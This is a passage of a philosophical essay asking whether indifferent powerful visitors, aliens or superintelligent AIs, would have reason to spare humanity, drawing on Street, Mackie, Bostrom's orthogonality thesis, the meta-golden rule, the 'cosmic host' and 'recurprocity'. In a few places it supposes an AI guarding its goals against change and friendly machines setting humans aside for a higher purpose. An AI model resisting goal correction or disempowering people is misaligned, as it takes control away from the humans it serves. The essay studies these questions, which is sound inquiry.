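The philosopher G. A. Cohen raises another objection in the same book. He describes an idealised Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and sees himself as that kind of man. The code can require him to do hideous things he would rather not do, so he seems to have obligations in just the way Korsgaard describes. She replied that these obligations are real in a sense, but that he would have to give up the role if he reflected far enough. This reply succeeds only if the rest of her argument is sound.

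David Enoch's 2006 paper "Agency, Shmagency" raises a different problem. Even if nobody counts as an agent without valuing others, the visitor could ask why she should be an agent. She might be content to be a "shmagent", who plans and builds much as an agent does but doesn't value others. Korsgaard's defenders say that the visitor can't avoid being an agent, since even deciding to give up agency would be an action. But being unable to avoid agency doesn't by itself give her a reason to meet its standards.

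### Street's coherent eccentrics

The American philosopher Sharon Street thinks an agent could be perfectly rational and have no reason to care about us. Her 2009 paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" discusses characters philosophers invent to test theories of reasons, including Derek Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, and a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer.

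Street holds that someone's reasons depend on what follows from their own values. Once we imagine in detail a Caligula whose values all fit together and never count against cruelty, she thinks it becomes much more plausible that he has no reason to stop. She suspects that people say he must have one because they are picturing an ordinary cruel human, who presumably also wants friends or peace of mind and could therefore find some reason to change.

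Visitors who had evolved on another planet would be good candidates for agents unlike us. Charles Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if humans grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Street developed this thought in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). Natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value. If moral truths are independent of what anyone values, either natural selection had nothing to do with them, in which case it would be a remarkable coincidence if human values were mostly correct, or it favoured ancestors who recognised them. Street thinks it is a better explanation that people who cared about their children simply left more descendants.

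Parfit could answer that we evolved the ability to reason and can use it to discover things we were not selected to know, as we do in mathematics. But mathematicians can check one another's proofs, and it is much harder to know how humans and a species of intelligent bees would settle a disagreement about whether it is wrong to kill one's brothers.

If Street's view is right, the visitors may have no reason to leave the Earth, but it doesn't follow that they have a right to it. Humans, whose values strongly favour staying alive, would have strong reason to fight them.

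### If no act is wrong

Error theorists think that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts, and that they always fail. J. L. Mackie defended this view in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He thought that when people call an act wrong, they mean there is an objective demand not to do it, which applies to everyone regardless of what they want. Mackie thought such demands would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe, because just knowing about one would have to make you want to obey it. He concluded that they do not exist.

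If Mackie is right, the claim that the visitors are doing wrong is false, and so is the claim that they are entitled to rule. A visitor who cites error theory is therefore in much the same position as the Athenian envoys at Melos, who did not argue that they had a right to rule.

Error theorists can still recommend moral rules. Mackie thought people needed rules to live together, and could go on making them without believing that they existed independently of us. But indifferent visitors would have little to gain from making rules with us, just as they would from Gauthier's bargains.

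### Intelligence and final goals

Nick Bostrom argued in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) that we cannot assume beings clever enough to cross the galaxy would also be wise enough to care about us. His orthogonality thesis states that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. An AI could be far more intelligent than any human and want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

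Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. This makes the thesis easier to accept, because even if Parfit might consider the sand counter deeply irrational, it could still outwit everyone who tried to stop it. The thesis is also only about which minds are possible, so it doesn't imply that the visitors' goals are a random draw from all possible goals. A species that had survived by cooperating for millions of years might well have learned to care about others.

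An Oxford University Press publication describes an objection it associates with Immanuel Kant. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because understanding the world helps with any goal. Superintelligent beings would therefore try to understand the universe and might discover a God or a cosmic purpose. Perhaps nobody could fully understand such a thing without adopting it as their own goal. Artificial minds might change even more than humans would, since they could reprogramme themselves.

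The argument's weak point is the step from knowing what God wants to wanting it too. The sand counter could discover what God wants and treat it as one more fact about the universe, useful if God might interfere with the counting. It would also have a reason to avoid changing its goals, because it would then stop counting sand.

Even if the objection succeeds, it may not help us, because the moral truth the visitors discover may be that humans do not matter. The same post warns that superintelligent beings might discover a God to whom humans are irrelevant. Machines carefully designed to be friendly might then realise this and reluctantly set humans aside for some higher purpose.

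### Acting wrongly and having a reason to stop

In ordinary life we rarely distinguish between telling someone that he is acting wrongly and telling him that he has a reason to stop. Most people care at least a little about others, or about what others think of them, so someone who is acting wrongly usually does have a reason to stop. The visitors, however, might act wrongly and have no reason to stop.

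Suppose the visitor shoots a child for sport, and nothing she cares about counts against it. Parfit would say that she acted wrongly and had a strong reason not to shoot. Korsgaard would agree, and add that the visitor was already committed to that reason. Williams would say that she was brutal but may have had no reason to hold back. Only the error theorist has to deny that she did anything wrong, and he would deny it even if she felt guilty.

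The visitor can't defend herself just by proving that she doesn't care. If she could, the most heartless people would be free to do the most harm, and anyone could gain permission to do harm by becoming more callous. A human court wouldn't acquit a burglar because he had never felt any sympathy for householders.

Some philosophers hold that we can fairly blame someone only if they had a reason to act differently. If that is true, and Williams was right about reasons, blaming the visitor may be a mistake. Humans could still say that the child had a claim to live and that the shooting violated it. They might think of the visitor less as a criminal than as someone extremely dangerous.

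But being right about the child would not save the next one. To persuade the visitor, humans would have to find something she does care about. A few people are already trying something similar with AI. *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) updates an open letter that asks future AIs to be nice to life on Earth. The letter is meant to start a discussion about which arguments for niceness would not depend on what a mind is made of, and whether minds with radically different concepts could follow them. Even a mind that cares only about itself might listen to the argument that it could one day meet something stronger.

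### The meta-golden rule

The Melians used a version of this argument when they told the Athenians that Athens might fall one day. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge stated it as a general rule in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993): "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He credited the idea to the British statistician I. J. Good, who had called it the "Meta-Golden Rule", but the wording is Vinge's paraphrase. Vinge remembered hearing of the rule sometime in the 1960s, could not find where Good had published it, and asked in his notes for help finding the source.

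While searching, Vinge came across the "metalaw" of Andrew Haley, a Washington lawyer. Time reported in 1956 that Haley doubted the ordinary golden rule would work in space, because beings of a different kind might not want what we want. He proposed treating them as they wish to be treated. A farmer following Haley's rule would ask what the pig wants, while a farmer following Good's would ask how he himself would want the visitors to treat him.

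*The Chief Entities* (Good, 1980), a revised version of a 1965 article, describes a universe in which the rule would be good advice, though it does not state the rule. Good argued that many civilisations must be millions of years older than ours, and that even if only a small proportion had survived, they could have settled the whole galaxy by now and formed a stable government. He thought they had probably been watching us since we began using radio, and that we might be living in a galactic zoo. He expected that, until we reached "cosmic maturity", fear of retaliation would influence our dealings with other worlds more than ethics would.

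Good also imagined humans finding elaborate cogwheel machines living on the moon. If the machines seemed to threaten human colonies, he thought, people would be tempted to destroy most of them and keep a few in captivity for research. People would feel less guilty about this if they believed the machines were not conscious, but they might do it anyway. If the galactic government then treated humans the same way, it would kill most of them.

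Good took the fact that nobody had yet annihilated us as strong evidence that a peaceful galactic government exists. But we would also expect to be alive if there were nobody else in the galaxy.

Vinge called the rule wonderful and paradoxical, and said most of his friends did not believe it because it is hard to say what anyone gains by following it. Following the ordinary golden rule often benefits people because their neighbours can return favours. A pig can do little for a farmer who treats it well, and although the visitors could do a great deal for the farmer, he has done nothing for them.

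Vinge added that if humans managed to follow the rule, this might tell us something about how plausible such kindness is in the universe. That seems right, but our kindness would only be evidence about how others behave. If you leave a tip in a café you will never visit again, you learn that at least one person tips without expecting anything back, and you may reasonably guess that others do too, but your tip doesn't cause them to. Decision theorists disagree about whether evidence of this kind can be a reason to act.

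### The cosmic host

Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) describes several ways a stronger being might influence how weaker ones behave. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings' preferences or agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligent AIs, gods, or whoever is running our simulation, if we live in one. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and would then contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

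Bostrom thinks the host could have some influence on Earth even if it has no way to get here. Suppose the visitors have relatives in a distant region that the host controls. The host can't see how the visitors treat us, but it can predict this, and it treats the relatives well or badly depending on its prediction. If the visitors know this, they have a reason to spare us even though the host will never come here. The visitors might also come within the host's reach later.

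According to Bostrom, we could have both prudential and moral reasons to respect the host's norms. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment has asked to keep the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if nobody could stop you from shutting it. He expects superintelligent beings to recognise both kinds of reason. But they might follow the moral ones only if they were morally motivated, so an indifferent visitor would be moved only by the prudential ones.

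Some of these prudential reasons might also disappear as the visitors learned more, since Bostrom notes that they may depend on particular kinds of uncertainty. A driver who doesn't know where the speed cameras are has a reason to drive slowly everywhere, but with a map she needs to slow down only near the cameras. Visitors who learned exactly what the host could predict might treat humans well only when it made a difference.

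The host's norms might not protect weak beings. The voting systems that Bostrom says the host could conceivably use include one that gives more powerful civilisations more votes and one that gives a vote for each joule of available energy. Under such rules, visitors who respected the host might have little reason to respect us. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the idea of a host relies on assumptions about what superintelligent AIs would want, how rational and expansionist aliens would be, and whether all such minds would come to think alike. The post says these assumptions need better grounding, and asks whether the idea is mostly unfalsifiable.

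### Recurprocity

Van Belle's version of the argument, in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (July 2026), relies on an AI's successors rather than distant aliens. He coins the word "recurprocity" for it, from "recursive" and "reciprocity". A superintelligent AI might treat humans well in the hope that its own more powerful successor would treat it well. The successor would have the same reason to be kind, since it might have a successor too.

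This makes the stronger being much more plausible, because the AI might build it itself, and it makes it easier to see how the AI's conduct could matter. A successor that learned from its predecessor's records might copy how the predecessor had treated humans, much as children who watch their parents care for a grandparent may later care for those parents.

Van Belle is highly confident in the principle but acknowledges that he has no empirical evidence for any of his principles. He is just as confident that superintelligent AIs would put their own needs above ours. He has low confidence that more sentient beings would be more moral, partly because power corrupts.

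Recurprocity also has a problem at the end of the chain. An AI that knew nothing stronger would ever follow it would have no reason of this kind to treat its predecessor well. If the predecessor foresaw this, it could not expect kindness in return for its own good behaviour, so it would lose its reason too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier AI, back to the one deciding what to do with humans. Recurprocity therefore depends on no AI knowing that it is the last in line, or on some AIs being kind for other reasons.

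### When restraint pays

We can work out roughly when the fear of something stronger would give an indifferent visitor a reason to spare us. Let *p* be the chance that there is a stronger being who will judge her, and *r* the chance that her conduct towards humans changes how it treats her. *L* is the loss she avoids if it treats her well, and *c* is what it costs her to spare us, measured in the same units as *L*. If she simply wants the best result on average, restraint pays when

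*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose *p* is 0.1, *L* is 1,000 and *c* is 10. If *r* is 0.2, her expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20, which is more than the cost, so she should spare us. If *r* is 0.05, the expected benefit is 5, which is less than the cost, so she should not. The benefit equals the cost when *r* is 0.1.

The visitor would find it very hard to tell whether *r* was 0.2 or 0.05. The stronger being might never learn what happened on Earth, or might learn of it and not care. It might even prefer ruthless subordinates. If there is a 0.2 chance that sparing humans would help her and a 0.12 chance that it would hurt her by the same amount, the net figure is 0.08 and her expected benefit is 8, so restraint is no longer in her interest.

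Making the threat bigger doesn't fix this. If the stronger being might torture the visitor for a million years, *L* could be so large that restraint would be in her interest even when *r* was tiny. But she can just as easily imagine a being that tortures visitors for showing mercy. Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, has the same problem, since some other god might punish believers. The visitor needs evidence about what stronger beings are like before she can know which to fear.

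Whether restraint is worthwhile also depends on how much the visitors would lose by it. They might lose only 1 by leaving one inhabited valley alone, so restraint would be worthwhile whenever *r* was above 0.01. If they gave up the whole Earth, they might lose 200. Restraint would then not be worthwhile even if *r* were 1, since the expected benefit could not exceed 100. Prudence would therefore be more likely to stop the visitors from hunting humans for fun than from taking land they badly wanted.

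Humans can apply the same condition to themselves. They are trying to build superintelligent AI, and Van Belle thinks such an AI might judge humanity partly by how it has treated other species. Nobody knows how likely this is. But giving a sow enough room to turn round is a minor burden compared with the harm a hostile superintelligence could do to us, so even a small chance of being judged this way might make it worthwhile.

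### Prudence and what humans are owed

Kant described a shopkeeper who never overcharges inexperienced customers, because a reputation for cheating would be bad for business. A child can safely buy bread from him, but her entitlement to a fair price isn't his reason for charging it. If he were retiring the next day and could cheat her without anyone ever finding out, he would lose his reason to be honest with her, though she would be just as entitled to a fair price.

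In the same way, the visitors might discover that no stronger being existed, or find a way to hide the Earth from one that did. They would lose their prudential reason to spare us, but being driven from our homes would be just as bad for us. If they had owed us a justification for driving us out, they would still owe us one.

Prudence also fails to explain how the visitors could wrong us. Suppose they destroyed humanity after estimating *r* at 0.05, and later learned that it had been 0.2. By the standard of prudence, their mistake was to take a bad risk with their own future. They might owe their own children an apology for endangering them, but this standard gives them no reason to think they had wronged any humans. It would also give a stronger being that enjoyed cruelty a reason to farm us.

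We would still be much better off if the visitors spared us out of fear than if they did not spare us. A prisoner whose guard fears inspectors is safer than one whose guard fears nobody. Humans trying to survive would be sensible to mention the cosmic host, even if they privately doubted it existed.

The meta-golden rule can also serve as a moral test, which applies even if no stronger being exists. As in the symmetry argument, the visitor then has to explain why she may do to us what a stronger being may not do to her.

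A completely indifferent visitor might reply that a stronger being may dominate weaker ones. She would be as consistent as Street's Caligula, and humans would have to find some way other than appealing to consistency to stop her.
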